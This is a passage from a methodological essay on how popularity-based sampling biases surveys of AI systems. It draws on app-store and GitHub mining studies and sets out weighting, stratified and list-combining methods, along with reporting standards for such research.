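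The inventory also leaves out the intelligence agencies, and the Defense Department doesn't list its individual uses, so some of the government's most dangerous applications are missing. Agencies decide for themselves what counts as AI, what counts as a separate use and which uses affect safety. An agency that divides one system into five entries will appear to use more AI, and one that overlooks a risk will appear to have safer systems. Federal agencies are also subject to AI rules that private employers don't face, so a testing rate from the inventory would be a poor estimate of the rate at banks or hospitals.

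## The same problem in app-store and open-source research

Researchers who study phone apps and open-source software have dealt with this problem for longer than those who study AI. They also have better access to what they study, because anyone can download a public project's code or read an app's store page, whereas outsiders can't examine a bank's internal AI assistant. Software researchers have therefore been able to repeat some popularity-based studies on other samples and see which findings still hold.

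### Apps with missing data

App researchers often leave out apps unintentionally because they can't collect data on all of them. Martin, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The App Sampling Problem for App Store Mining*, tested how much this matters. They gathered 2,729,103 user reviews, found 106,891 requests in them, and grouped the apps by whether their review data was complete, partial or missing. The three groups differed significantly in price, rating and download rank.

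A researcher who kept only the apps with complete data would therefore have studied an unusual set. "Significantly" means only that chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. Even a small difference can be significant in a large dataset, so the result doesn't show how wrong the researcher would be. Researchers surveying AI products could make the same mistake by dropping every product with incomplete documentation.

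Martin and colleagues also found that some correlations held in all three groups, and they suggest looking for these as one way to work with samples that are probably biased. In the last version of the earlier example, capability and safety are unrelated, yet among popular systems 75% of the capable ones are safe, compared with 67% of the incapable ones. Among unpopular systems, 33% of the capable ones are safe, compared with 47% of the incapable ones. A researcher with data on both groups would see the contradiction and distrust the relationship.

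The check can also fail. If a system with both qualities has a 30% chance of being popular instead of 60%, capable systems look less safe than incapable ones in both groups. The gap is seven points among popular systems and less than half a point among the others, so a researcher who compared only the direction of the gaps would be misled. The check also requires data on unpopular systems, which most AI surveys don't have.

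### When favouring popular apps suits the question

A sample that favours popular apps can suit one research question but not another. Achara, Acs and Castelluccia (2015), in *On the Unicity of Smartphone Applications*, studied how easily someone could identify people from their apps. If a company shares its users' app lists without names, an advertiser that knows a few of one person's apps may find that only one list contains them all, and so learn what else that person has installed.

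The data covered 54,893 Android users and 92,210 apps. For combinations of one to ten apps, the researchers estimated what share of the combinations in the data belonged to only one user. There were far too many combinations to check them all, so they took samples in two ways.

The simpler way is to pick a random user and then pick random apps from that user's list. This favours popular combinations, because a combination that 1,000 people have can come up through any of them. The second way draws combinations by the same method but accepts popular ones less often, by just enough to give every combination an equal chance.

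The first method gave lower estimates of uniqueness, by up to 50 percentage points for small combinations of apps. The difference shrank as the number of apps grew. With the second method, 75% of pairs and 99% of combinations of six were unique.

The gap arises because many apps have very few users. If each app counts once, more than half can identify someone on their own, because they appeared on only one user's list. But users had 42 apps on average, which makes about 2.3 million installations in total, and the apps with one user account for only 2% to 4% of them. A randomly chosen installation would therefore rarely be of an app that identifies its owner.

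Achara and colleagues treat the lower figures as underestimates because they want every combination to count equally. But they accept that the first method describes an attacker who is more likely to know about popular apps, such as an advertiser whose code is built into them. I think the first method deserves more credit, because it also describes an attacker who learns a few of a random person's apps, picked at random, which is close to what a worried user would want to know about.

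Neither set of figures describes all Android users. Android had about a billion users at the time, and uniqueness fell as the researchers added more people to the data.

### Updates, prices and changing lists

Unpopular apps may also get less maintenance. *A Longitudinal Study of Google Play* (Potharaju, Rahman and Carbunar, 2018) followed 160,000 apps from April to November 2012. About 74% had fewer than 1,000 downloads, and only 0.7% had more than 100,000. Of all the apps, 24% received an update during this period.

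Apps with fewer than 1,000 downloads received few updates or none. Apps with 1,000 to 100,000 downloads received the most, and those above 100,000 received somewhat fewer, perhaps because large companies test more before release. A researcher who compared only the most and least downloaded apps would have missed the peak in the middle.

Updates are a weak sign of security. An unmaintained app can't receive a fix for a new flaw, but a wallpaper app may never need one. One app with 50 to 100 downloads had 111 updates in about six months, probably because its developer was still building it. The study doesn't show whether popular apps were more secure than less popular ones.

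It does show that leaving apps out can sometimes be right. The median price was $0.99 for all the apps but $1.31 for those updated within the past year. A developer pricing a new app should probably use the higher figure, since many of the cheaper apps seemed to be abandoned, while someone describing what the store contains should use the lower one.

Rankings also change quickly. The researchers recorded the store's top lists every hour for about four months. Only four of the top 24 paid apps at the start were still in the top 24 at the end, compared with 16 of the top 24 free apps. Two teams that studied the top 24 paid apps a few months apart could have studied mostly different apps.

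Even this large dataset had a limited sampling frame. The collection started from about 200 hand-picked apps and followed the store's links to similar ones, so it could not reach an app that no other page linked to.

### How software researchers choose projects

Popularity is one of the most common ways to choose software projects for research. Tutko, Mockus and Henley (2022), in *How are Software Repositories Mined?*, reviewed 286 papers from three conferences between 2018 and 2020. Of these, 125 (44%) selected projects by popularity and 38 (13%) selected them at random. Many of the 38 applied another filter first, and no two drew their random sample in the same way.

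*The Fault in Our Stars* (Maj, Muroya and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern at one of these conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of 41 papers that used a subset of GitHub projects, 21 selected them by stars, ten used other thresholds and only five sampled at random. The other five gave too little information to tell how they chose projects.

Researchers usually choose projects by stars because GitHub is full of homework, tests and abandoned experiments. In a random sample of a million Java projects, the median project had seven days between its first change and its last. Stars are also convenient, because GitHub lets researchers search by stars but not by properties of the code. Maj and colleagues suspect that researchers also use stars partly because earlier papers did.

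But filtering by stars excludes far more than homework projects. A minimum of ten stars removes 98% of the Java projects. Maj and colleagues instead removed projects with fewer than 100 lines of code, less than seven days of history or fewer than ten recorded changes, which left 29% of the Java projects. The ten-star minimum would keep at most 7% of the projects that pass this lenient filter, even if every project with ten or more stars passed it.

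Projects with many stars are also unusual in other ways. The 1,000 most-starred Java projects had a median history of about seven years, and many had been inactive for years. Borges and Valente add that selecting by stars may favour well-marketed projects over well-engineered ones. Samples chosen this way can also include jokes, such as a repository that dared people to star junk.

Popularity can fill a sample with near-copies too. *FSE/CACM Rebuttal²* (Berger, Maj and colleagues, 2019) criticises a well-known study of whether some programming languages lead to more bugs. The study's 729 projects, chosen by stars, included 17 variants of the software behind bitcoin. If these share code, a single old bug could count many times. The original researchers did not dispute this, but nobody corrected for it, so its effect on the results is unknown.

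### What a star threshold finds and misses

Precision and recall measure how well a rule selects the projects a researcher wants. Precision is the share of selected projects that are the right kind, and recall is the share of all projects of the right kind that the rule selects.

Munaiah, Kroh and colleagues (2017), in *Curating GitHub for Engineered Software Projects*, tested how well a threshold of ten stars identifies engineered projects, meaning ones built with sound engineering practices. They used 200 repositories that they had already classified as engineered or not. Of the repositories that met the threshold, 97% were engineered projects (precision), but only 32% of the engineered projects met it (recall). They also trained programs to recognise engineered projects, and the best had a precision of 82% and a recall of 86%.

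Suppose there are 100 engineered projects in a larger collection:

| Rule | Projects selected | Engineered | Not engineered | Engineered projects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least ten stars | 33 | 32 | 1 | 68 |
| Trained program | 105 | 86 | 19 | 14 |

The star rule is excellent for finding a few good examples, but much worse for estimating how common a practice is among engineered projects, because it misses two-thirds of them. If the practice is 20 percentage points more common among the projects the rule finds than among those it misses, the cut-off formula gives an error of 0.68 × 20, or 13.6 points. The same difference would cause an error of only 2.8 points for the trained program, although the 19 projects that don't belong in its sample would add further error.

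Selecting projects with the program would also bias a study of their software engineering practices. *Curating GitHub for engineered software projects*, an earlier version of the same paper, explains that the program was trained using measurements of those practices in each repository. The share of selected projects that follow them would therefore be high because of the selection. The AI Agent Index has a similar problem when it admits companies for signing safety commitments and then records their safety frameworks.

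### A protocol and five repeated studies

Maj and colleagues propose that researchers document five steps:

1. **Population hypothesis:** describe the projects that the conclusion should apply to, such as programs by students learning JavaScript.
2. **Frame oracle:** give a rule, which a computer can apply, for deciding whether a project belongs. It should use properties of the project itself. For the students, the rule might accept projects with a single JavaScript file by a user who has never contributed code before.
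3. **Sampling strategy:** explain how to choose from the projects that pass, precisely enough for someone else to draw the same sample.
4. **Validity:** argue that the rule and the strategy produce a representative sample, and discuss what could make it unrepresentative.
5. **Reproduction artifacts:** publish data and code that let others repeat the study exactly or run it on different projects.

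They had to guess at some of these details in the four papers they examined most closely, so the first step needs writing down, although it may look obvious. One paper took its projects from lists of the 1,000 most-starred, yet it reported applying no filter to the projects it collected and said this made its results more general.

To find out whether the choice of projects matters, Maj and colleagues repeated these four studies and a fifth on other samples, most of them random draws from projects that met basic conditions such as a minimum size or age. The table shows four of the five:

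| Subject | With popular projects | With other samples |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of eight method calls in Java code | Use rose by 13 points over several years | Changes of −2, 0.6 and 0.7 points |
| A tool that corrects code formatting | 94% of its corrections were right | 90% to 95%, with significantly lower results in three of ten samples |
| Code patterns linked to errors, in deep-learning and ordinary projects | Small and large projects differed | Large projects never differed, and small ones did in one of three samples |
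| Type annotations, which label the kinds of data in Python code | 5.5% of changes to the code affected them | 2.1% of changes affected them |

The fifth study had found that only 2% of repositories contain no documentation, and random samples gave a clearly different share.

The first row is the most convincing evidence against selecting projects by stars. The original study had concluded that programmers increasingly use long method chains, which are series of calls written one after another in a single expression. Maj and colleagues measured popular and random projects with the same program, so the choice of program can't explain the different results. Each random sample had only 250 projects per year, and chance alone could move one sample's change by up to nine points. But three samples showed almost no change, so a 13-point rise among Java projects in general is very unlikely.

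The evidence on code patterns is weaker because only six of the deep-learning projects were small, so a real difference could easily fail to reach significance. The large projects also no longer differed when the researchers drew a new sample of popular projects, so popularity can't be the whole explanation.

The study of type annotations concluded from both samples that most Python code still lacks them. The random sample gave stronger support for this, since its projects had under 250,000 annotations by 2021, compared with nearly 800,000 in the popular ones. But the repeat study also left out projects started before 2015, when Python introduced the feature, so popularity may not explain all of the difference.

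A broad conclusion can hold despite a biased sample if the margin is large enough. If 95% of popular projects lack a feature, and popular projects are more likely than others to have it, it is safe to conclude that most projects lack it. Sampling bias is more likely to make precise percentages and trends wrong. These five studies can't show how often star-based research goes wrong, because Maj and colleagues could repeat only papers with working code whose inputs they could change, so their own sample had a selection problem too.

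### Random sampling after a cut-off

A researcher can sample at random and still leave out nearly everything unpopular. In *What's Inside a GitHub Repository?*, Hora, Montandon and Costa (2026) examined the files in 10,000 repositories, drawn at random from a pool of 116,013. To be in the pool, a repository needed at least 100 stars, at least 100 recorded changes and some activity in 2026, and it could not be a copy of another project.

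Hora and colleagues drew repositories at random, which gave them a less popular sample than a ranking would have, as they intended. The median repository in their sample had 211 stars, far fewer than any of the 10,000 most-starred. But a repository with 99 stars still had no chance of selection, just as it would have had none in a study of the top-ranked repositories. They acknowledge that their findings may not apply to less popular or less active projects.

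They found a CLAUDE.md file in 9.0% of the 10,000 sampled repositories, an AGENTS.md file in 8.5%, and a security policy (SECURITY.md) in 13.5%. The margin of error for the first figure is about ±0.6 percentage points. That margin applies only to the 116,013 repositories that passed the filters, not to GitHub as a whole.

Filters other than stars also affect a survey's results. Díaz and colleagues found instruction files for agents in 51.2% of repositories with more than 100 stars. Hora and colleagues used almost the same threshold, but at most 21% of the repositories in their sample had a CLAUDE.md, an AGENTS.md or the equivalent file for GitHub Copilot. That upper limit is the sum of the shares for the three files, which assumes that no repository had more than one of them. The main reason for the difference is probably that Díaz and colleagues included only repositories in which an agent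 had already proposed a change.

The same study also describes how repositories changed over ten years, but survivorship bias affects this comparison. Its figures for 2016 come from the 2,591 sampled repositories that already existed then, all of which were still active and had at least 100 stars in 2026. The share with a licence file rose from 50.8% in 2016 to 73.1% in 2026, but the first figure leaves out every project abandoned in between. If abandoned projects were less likely to have licences, the true share in 2016 was lower and the real increase was larger.

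### Security practices and reported vulnerabilities

The studies discussed so far concern ordinary software features. Two studies from the same research group reached opposite conclusions about whether projects with better security practices have fewer flaws, a question closer to AI safety.

Both used the OpenSSF Scorecard, a tool that checks GitHub repositories for practices such as reviewing code before accepting it. It scores each practice from 0 to 10 and combines the results into an overall score. Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, compared overall scores with the number of vulnerabilities that public databases listed for packages from npm and PyPI, the main registry for Python code. Each extra point was associated with about 0.5 more reported vulnerabilities, although the researchers had expected fewer. The score explained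 only 4% of the variation in vulnerability counts.

The scrutiny effect could produce this result, as Zahan and colleagues suggest. The packages were very popular, with an average of 72 million downloads a year and 427 other packages that used them directly. If such packages also have larger teams and better practices, good practices will appear alongside long lists of vulnerabilities without causing them. Good practices may also lengthen the list by helping people find flaws. The researchers could not separate these explanations because their model did not account for popularity.

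The way they selected packages could also have caused the result. They started with scores for 958,547 packages but kept only the 2,422 with at least one reported vulnerability, or about 0.25%. This left out every package whose good practices had kept its record clean. An invented example shows how much this can matter:

| | 100 careful packages | 100 careless packages |
|---|---|---|
| No vulnerabilities | 95 | 60 |
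| At least one | 5, with three each | 40, with two each |
| Average, all packages | 0.15 | 0.8 |
| Average, only those with at least one | 3 | 2 |

The careless packages have five times as many vulnerabilities on average, but a researcher who studied only packages with at least one vulnerability would conclude that the careful ones are worse.

Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, returned to the question with 146,951 npm packages, including packages without vulnerabilities. This time, they found that higher scores were associated with fewer vulnerabilities after accounting for each package's downloads, age, size, number of contributors and number of direct dependencies (other packages its code uses). They found the same when they matched high- and low-scoring packages that were otherwise similar.

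The second study's researchers attribute the earlier result to its small dataset. Size alone is not a good explanation, because the earlier relationship was unlikely to be due to chance. The second study also included packages without vulnerabilities and allowed for popularity, which may better explain the difference, but it changed what was counted as well. The first study counted flaws that people had reported in the package itself, while the second counted unfixed flaws in the project and everything it depends on. An obscure package therefore inherits the known flaws of any famous package it uses, even if nobody has examined the obscure one. The second count probably depends less on how closely people have examined a package, but it also partly measures how promptly developers update their dependencies.

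Part of the new relationship may also come from how the score is calculated. Zahan and Williams describe the overall score as an average of 18 checks, one of which is whether the project has unfixed vulnerabilities, so a package with many of them would get a lower score for that reason alone. When they tested practices individually, code review was still associated with more vulnerabilities, even among matched packages. Projects with more contributors are much more likely to review code, and the matching may not have completely removed this difference.

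The second study also gives the clearest example of a relationship that changes with popularity. For 22,083 packages, the researchers could measure how long developers kept using a vulnerable dependency after a fixed version became available. After matching similar packages, they found that higher scores went with slower fixes overall. But when they split the packages at the median number of downloads, higher scores went with faster fixes in the more popular half and slower fixes in the less popular half. They suggest that security practices may be a burden for small, old projects with few people to do the work. Someone who had studied only popular packages would have recommended these practices for speeding up fixes, and that advice could have been wrong for the less popular half.

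Even the larger study leaves out most of npm, keeping only 7% of the 2.1 million packages it began with. The largest loss came from excluding packages that no other package used. This is a very low popularity threshold, but it removed 77% of the packages that had reached that stage. Another 26,048 repositories produced no score, and most of the 100 that were checked had become private or disappeared.

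### What carries over to AI systems

These lessons apply most directly to AI systems that anyone can download. Open models, MCP servers and agent skills are on public sites, and a program can scan thousands of them, as several studies of their flaws did. A researcher could use the five-step protocol for them almost unchanged. For example, the population might be MCP servers that can send email, and a program could check each server's code to see whether it can. The researcher then wouldn't rely on stars, which people can also buy.

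Zahan and Williams's way of counting inherited flaws could also be applied to AI. A product built on another company's model depends on it much as a package depends on another package. If researchers find a weakness in the model, they could count it for every product that uses the model, famous or obscure. This would reduce the effect of unequal scrutiny, but researchers would need to know which model each product uses, and a product may have filters that block the weakness.

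Hosted AI services, which run on the provider's computers, are a much worse fit. Maj and colleagues mention commercial software as a population that is easy to describe but mostly impossible for researchers to sample, because its code isn't public. The Scorecard can check whether a project requires code review by looking at its public repository. An outsider who sends questions to a chatbot, however, sees the answers but not what matters most for safety, such as what tests the company ran before release, how it monitors misuse and who can switch the system off.

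Researchers can download an AI assistant's phone app and see which permissions it requests, such as access to contacts or the microphone. But if the app sends each question to a model on a server, they can't tell from the downloaded file how the model will respond. Scanning the app would therefore work fairly well for studying privacy, but it would hardly help researchers find out whether the assistant gives dangerous advice.

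Repeating a study is also harder with hosted services. Maj and colleagues could examine Python projects as they had been on 1 April 2020 because GitHub keeps a complete history of each project's files, though they still had trouble with projects that had vanished. A chatbot's provider can replace the model or change its instructions without changing the product's name. If a new sample then gives a different result, researchers may be unable to tell whether the difference comes from the choice of systems or from changes to them.

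Testing behaviour also takes more work than scanning code. A program that looks for a file gets the same answer every time, while a chatbot may refuse a dangerous request once and comply the next time. Researchers have to repeat each request, and they may need a paid account for each service. They can therefore test fewer systems, which makes it tempting to return to the most popular ones.

The problem of scrutiny is also harder to avoid with hosted services. Software researchers who distrust lists of reported flaws can run the same scanner on popular and obscure packages. An outsider can test hosted services with the same questions but can't inspect the providers' security, so evidence about that security comes mainly from the providers' own disclosures and from incidents that somebody noticed.

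## Sampling methods that reduce the distortion

A researcher who can examine only 30 AI systems doesn't have to choose the 30 most popular. The best sample depends on whether the research question is about users, systems or the worst case, and a sample that suits one of these questions can be nearly useless for another.

### Sampling in proportion to use

For a per-user question, a researcher can draw systems at random, with each system's chance of selection equal to its share of use. In the invented case of 1,000 systems, suppose the 20 popular ones share their 90% of use equally. Each then has a 4.5% chance of selection on each draw, while the 980 little-used systems average about 0.01% each. A system can be drawn more than once and counts each time.

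About 27 of 30 draws will be popular systems and three will be little-used ones. Each system is drawn in proportion to its use, so on average 74% of draws land on a tested system, which is the correct per-user rate. A plain average of the draws is therefore enough, and weighting them by use as well would count use twice. The method also works with a dominant product, because a chatbot with half of all use comes up in about half of the draws.

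Thirty draws leave a margin of error of about 16 percentage points and include only about 18 different systems, because some are drawn more than once. When use is this concentrated, it is better to examine all 20 popular systems, weight them by use, and fill the other ten places with little-used systems picked at random. Only a tenth of the estimate then depends on chance, and the margin of error falls to about 2.5 points. Both methods need accurate usage figures, because errors in download counts would carry over into the results.

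### Weighting by the chance of selection

For a per-system question, the researcher has to undo any advantage that popular systems had in the selection. The standard way is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952. It weights each sampled system by one over its chance of selection:

estimated rate = sum of (y ÷ π) ÷ N

The sum runs over the sampled systems. For each one, y is 1 if it has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and π is its chance of entering the sample. N is the number of systems in the population.

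Suppose there are 100 AI assistants, and a researcher gives the popular ones a better chance:

| Group | Assistants | Chance of selection | Examined | Safety-tested | Weight | Estimated number tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 10 | 1 in 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Obscure | 90 | 1 in 10 | 9 | 3 | 10 | 30 |

The weighted estimate is 38 tested assistants out of 100, or 38%, whereas an unweighted count of the sample gives 7 of 14, or 50%. The weighted total is correct on average because each tested obscure assistant has a one in ten chance of being sampled and counts as 10 when it is, so it adds an average of 1. Díaz and colleagues used the same calculation to reweight their four strata.

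The estimator varies widely from sample to sample when some systems have a very small chance of selection. In the 30 draws in proportion to use, each little-used system had about a 0.3% chance of appearing, so its weight is about 327. With three such systems in the sample, the estimated per-system rate would be roughly 2%, 34%, 67% or 100%, depending on whether none, one, two or all three have safety tests, while the true rate is 21.2%. A sample that estimates the per-user rate well can therefore estimate the per-system rate very poorly, even with the correct weights.

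### Searching by hazard

To find the most dangerous systems, a researcher can choose them by traits that would make them dangerous, such as their permissions or field of use, regardless of size. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 systems can run commands on a user's computer without asking, and there is an 80% chance the most dangerous system is among them. Examining 20 of those 40 at random gives a 40% chance of including it, compared with 2% for 20 picked at random from all 1,000.

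Researchers can use the AI Agent Index to narrow a list by such criteria. Staufer and colleagues found six business agents that can work without any human involvement once an event, such as a new email, triggers them, and four agents that act autonomously but have no documented way for a user to stop them. Both groups include IBM's watsonx and the office automation tool n8n. A researcher worried about runaway agents could test these two first, then look for little-known products with the same two properties. The tests might show that both agents are easy to stop and that only the documentation is missing.

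Choosing systems by subject can also work better than choosing them by popularity, as it did for custom GPTs. But searching for hazardous subjects finds only the dangers the researcher thought of. It also can't show how common a flaw is, because the researcher picks systems that are likely to have one.

### A survey with room for 30 systems

Many surveys have to answer both per-user and per-system questions on one budget. A reasonable compromise is to examine the largest systems in full and draw the rest at random from smaller strata. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many of 600 AI products have published safety test results, and finds the following:

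| Stratum | Products | Share of use | Examined | With published results | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 8 | 70% | 8 | 6 (75%) | None needed |
| Large | 52 | 20% | 8 | 4 (50%) | 16% to 84% |
| Medium | 140 | 8% | 8 | 2 (25%) | 3% to 65% |
| Small | 400 | 2% | 6 | 1 (17%) | 0.4% to 64% |

The intervals are very wide. The usual formula for a margin of error, which Gorostidi and colleagues give for sampling repositories, is 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the rate and n is the number examined. At a rate of 50%, the margin is 35 points either way for eight systems and 40 for six. The formula is unreliable for so few systems, so the table uses an exact calculation. Even if none of the six small products had published results, the true rate among small products could be as high as 46%. If the rate in each of the three sampled strata were 50%, estimating all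 three to within 10 points would take about 170 systems.

A researcher with 30 places therefore shouldn't conclude much about any one of the smaller strata, or claim that medium products do better than small ones. The combined estimates are more useful. The next table compares three ways to use the 30 places, assuming the rates found above are the true ones and products in the same stratum are used equally.

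| Choice of 30 | Products with a chance of selection | Per-system rate (truly 22%) | Per-user rate (truly 65%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most popular | 30 | 57% | 72%, if weighted by use |
| Eight largest, rest by stratum | 600 | 22%, give or take 21 points | 65%, give or take 7 points |
| All at random | 600 | 22%, give or take 15 points | No useful estimate |

Unlike a sample of the 30 most popular products, the mixed design gives the other 570 a chance of selection. The products it examines still account for about 74% of all use, compared with 78% for the top 30. Its estimate of the per-system rate is imprecise because six small products represent 400. A purely random sample estimates that rate more precisely, but about two-thirds of such samples would include none of the eight largest products. If the per-system rate matters most, the researcher should move places from the large and medium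 strata to the small one.

Baltes and Ralph point out that random selection doesn't guarantee a representative sample, and that a non-random sample can be more representative. An expert might well pick six small products with a better spread of countries, prices and purposes than a random draw would. But nobody could calculate a margin of error for that sample, and experts are least likely to know about the smallest products.

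### Combining lists

All of these designs need a list to draw from, and a single list may leave out a large part of the population. This gap can be easy to overlook when the list comes from someone else's tool. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) found that adoption of coding agents was more than twice as high as in their earlier study. The tool they used to find projects monitors only those with at least ten stars, so the finding does not cover new projects with fewer.

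Sampling from a broader list of projects can help. *More Effective Software Repository Mining* (Tutko, Henley and Mockus, 2020) describes World of Code, a database that covers many code-hosting sites besides GitHub. Researchers can use it to select projects by number of commits (recorded changes), authors or files instead of stars. Its updates are often months apart, so it would miss the newest AI projects.

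Researchers can also merge several lists. *Scanning the Harness* (2026), a study of risky settings in add-ons and configurations for AI coding agents, combined GitHub topic labels, mentions of certain file names in project descriptions, thirty curated lists and several plugin marketplaces. The study notes that all these sources favour projects that advertise or distribute tools for agents. Adding more lists of the same kind would find few projects that their owners never promoted.

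Merging lists also requires removing duplicates before drawing the sample. If a researcher instead draws 15 systems from each of two lists of equal length, a system on both lists is about twice as likely to be selected as a system on only one. Well-known systems probably appear on more lists, so popularity would influence the sample again.

### Estimating what both lists miss

Researchers can estimate how many systems are on neither of two lists from how much the lists overlap. Biologists count fish in a similar way, by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many of a later catch have marks.

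Suppose list A has 300 AI products, list B has 200, and 100 are on both. List A therefore contains half of the products on list B. If it also contains half of all products, there must be 600 in total. In general:

estimated total = products on A × products on B ÷ products on both

The two lists together contain 400 different products, so about 200 are on neither. This estimate holds only if being on one list makes a product no more or less likely to be on the other.

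The estimate can fail badly when both lists favour popular systems. Suppose there are 200 popular systems and 800 obscure ones, and each list independently includes 80% of the popular systems and 10% of the obscure ones:

| | On list A | On list B | On both | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 160 | 160 | 128 | 200 | 200 |
| Obscure | 80 | 80 | 8 | 800 | 800 |
| All together | 240 | 240 | 136 | 424 | 1,000 |

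The lists look nearly complete because they share so many popular systems. A researcher who used only the bottom row would conclude that the lists miss about 80 systems, when they actually miss 656.

Separate estimates for popular and obscure systems give the right total here, but the estimate for obscure systems depends on just eight matches. It would be 1,600 with four matches and 533 with 12. The correction also fails if the lists favour systems for some other reason, such as having a website in English.

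Other problems push the estimate up. If one list covers consumer products and the other covers business software, they overlap little even if each is nearly complete for its own kind. The measured overlap also shrinks when researchers fail to recognise the same system on both lists. Das and Guha's two lists of Dutch government systems have only nine confirmed matches, so the formula gives about 28,000 systems, which is probably far too high. Adding more public lists doesn't reveal internal systems that appear on none of them, and researchers can only calculate bounds on how many of those exist.

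### Methods for drawing and describing samples

In 2024, Gorostidi and colleagues proposed a four-step method for drawing representative samples of software repositories, and applied it to 674,827 repositories on Hugging Face:

1. Choose the variables that matter to the study, such as the number of likes or the type of repository.
2. Deal with missing values and divide each variable into strata. For numbers such as likes, a clustering program finds the dividing lines.
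3. If there are several variables, combine their strata.
4. Draw at random from each stratum, in proportion to its size.

One example grouped repositories by type (three types) and number of likes (three bands), then drew a sample of 385, enough for a margin of error of five percentage points. All 385 came from the lowest band, 0 to 437 likes, because the proportional share for the 207 repositories with more likes was only about a tenth of one repository.

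This sample would be good for per-system questions, because every repository below the top bands had about the same chance of selection and the repositories in those bands are too few to matter. It would be poor for per-user questions, because it has no data on the best-known models. Adding all 207 of them as a separate stratum would fix this, but would require examining 592 repositories instead of 385.

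Averages can need much larger samples than percentages. With their method, estimating the average of 1.13 likes per repository to within about 10% took more than 55,000 repositories, because most repositories have no likes while a few have thousands. A researcher estimating the average number of incidents per AI system could face the same difficulty.

Equal samples are often better than proportional ones for comparing groups. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) sampled 500 repositories from each of two popularity groups in the dataset of 116,211 that Díaz and colleagues also used. If the groups were divided at 100 stars, each popular repository in the sample would represent about six repositories and each less popular one about 227, so estimating an overall rate would require very unequal weights.

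Choosing the right weights requires knowing exactly how the researchers drew the sample. *Modeling Sampling Workflows for Code Repositories* (Lefeuvre, Combemale and colleagues, January 2026) presents a small programming language for recording this. Each line is one step, such as filtering, grouping or random selection, and a computer can rerun the steps and report how many projects remain after each.

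Their main example starts with 27.1 million repositories from a public archive and keeps those with changes since the start of 2023. It then separates 475,832 projects with fewer than five contributors from 174,563 with five or more, draws 10,000 from each group and merges them. The recorded counts show that larger projects are 27% of the filtered list but half of the sample, so a plain average would give them too much influence. The correct weights are about 48 for the smaller projects and 17 for the larger ones.

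The researchers also tried to write out the methods of 35 papers that sampled code repositories, and succeeded for 24. The other 11 descriptions were too vague. For example, they required a "sufficient" number of commits or "popular" libraries without defining those terms. A researcher can use the language to check whether a sample resembles the list it came from, but still has to argue that the list resembles the population.

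### Depth, breadth and language models

There is a good argument for examining few systems. A larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a researcher's misunderstanding of each system. Staufer and colleagues prioritize depth, and found, for instance, that a single product can range from an ordinary chat, where the user directs everything, to a research mode that works largely by itself. A quick survey might record only one of these. Filling in their 45 fields for all 600 products in the invented survey would require 27,000 entries, 20 times as many as in the index.

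Staufer and colleagues suggest that language models with search tools could extend coverage. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) describes a program that searched the web for documentation on 50 AI models. Three language models then rated each topic as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and the majority decided the rating. This cost less than $3 in total. At the same rate, a researcher could cover all 600 products for about $36.

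It is harder to tell whether the ratings are right. Mamirov and colleagues tried the program on many kinds of model, which shows that it runs on varied documents but not that a careful reader would agree with its ratings. Voting also can't correct a failed search, because if the search misses a safety report, all three language models will probably rate the topic as absent.

Such failures may be more common for obscure products, whose documents are harder to find. Suppose 40% of both popular and obscure products have a safety report, and the program misses 5% of the reports on popular products and 30% of those on obscure ones. It would find reports for 38% of popular products and 28% of obscure ones, so popular products would wrongly appear more likely to have a report.

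Two established indices used language models under human supervision. Staufer and colleagues had a model check their entries, then verified each of its suggestions and sources by hand. Wan and colleagues found that AI agents helped them discover information about companies but couldn't replace their own search, and they reviewed every item the agents found. Both teams used models from 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes.

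A researcher can measure those mistakes by checking a random sample of the results. Suppose a program finds safety reports for 100 of 400 small products and none for the other 300. The researcher checks 20 products from each group and finds that 18 in the first group do have a report, but so do four in the second. The corrected estimate is 90% of 100 plus 20% of 300, which is 150 products, or 37.5% instead of 25%. The correction is uncertain, though, because it relies on only four cases out of 20 in the second group.

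Combining broad automated coverage with a small human check is probably the best use of a limited budget for studying disclosure. It is much less useful for studying safety practices, because a language model that reads public documents can't find tests that a company never mentioned.

### What a study should report

Readers can correct for a sample's bias, or at least judge its direction, only if the study says how it chose its systems. The protocol by Maj and colleagues covers the population and the method of selection. For AI systems, which change and disappear quickly, a study should report six things:

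- **Intended population:** which systems the conclusions are about. "AI agents" is too vague, but "general-purpose agents on sale to the public in the EU in June 2026" is something a reader can check.
- **List used:** the register, store or search that supplied the systems, with the exact search terms and any threshold built into the tool.
- **Selection date:** the day on which systems had to qualify. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) is a good model. It covers 22,854 GitHub repositories that had at least 1,000 stars on 16 October 2026, recent activity and one of thirteen main programming languages.
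- **Exclusions:** how many systems each rule removed. *Scanning the Harness* gives a count for every step from 9,295 candidates to 3,171, including 1,633 that it dropped because they contained only instruction files. It published full scan results only for the projects it kept, so readers can't test how much these rules changed its findings.
- **Attrition:** how many selected systems the researchers couldn't examine, separately for each stratum, and whether they had vanished, refused access or caused a technical failure. Researchers shouldn't quietly replace a missing system with one that is easier to reach.
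- **Results by stratum:** the number of systems in each stratum, its share of use, how many the researchers examined and how many had the property. From these figures, anyone can calculate both a per-system and a per-user rate, and recalculate them when better data on use become available.
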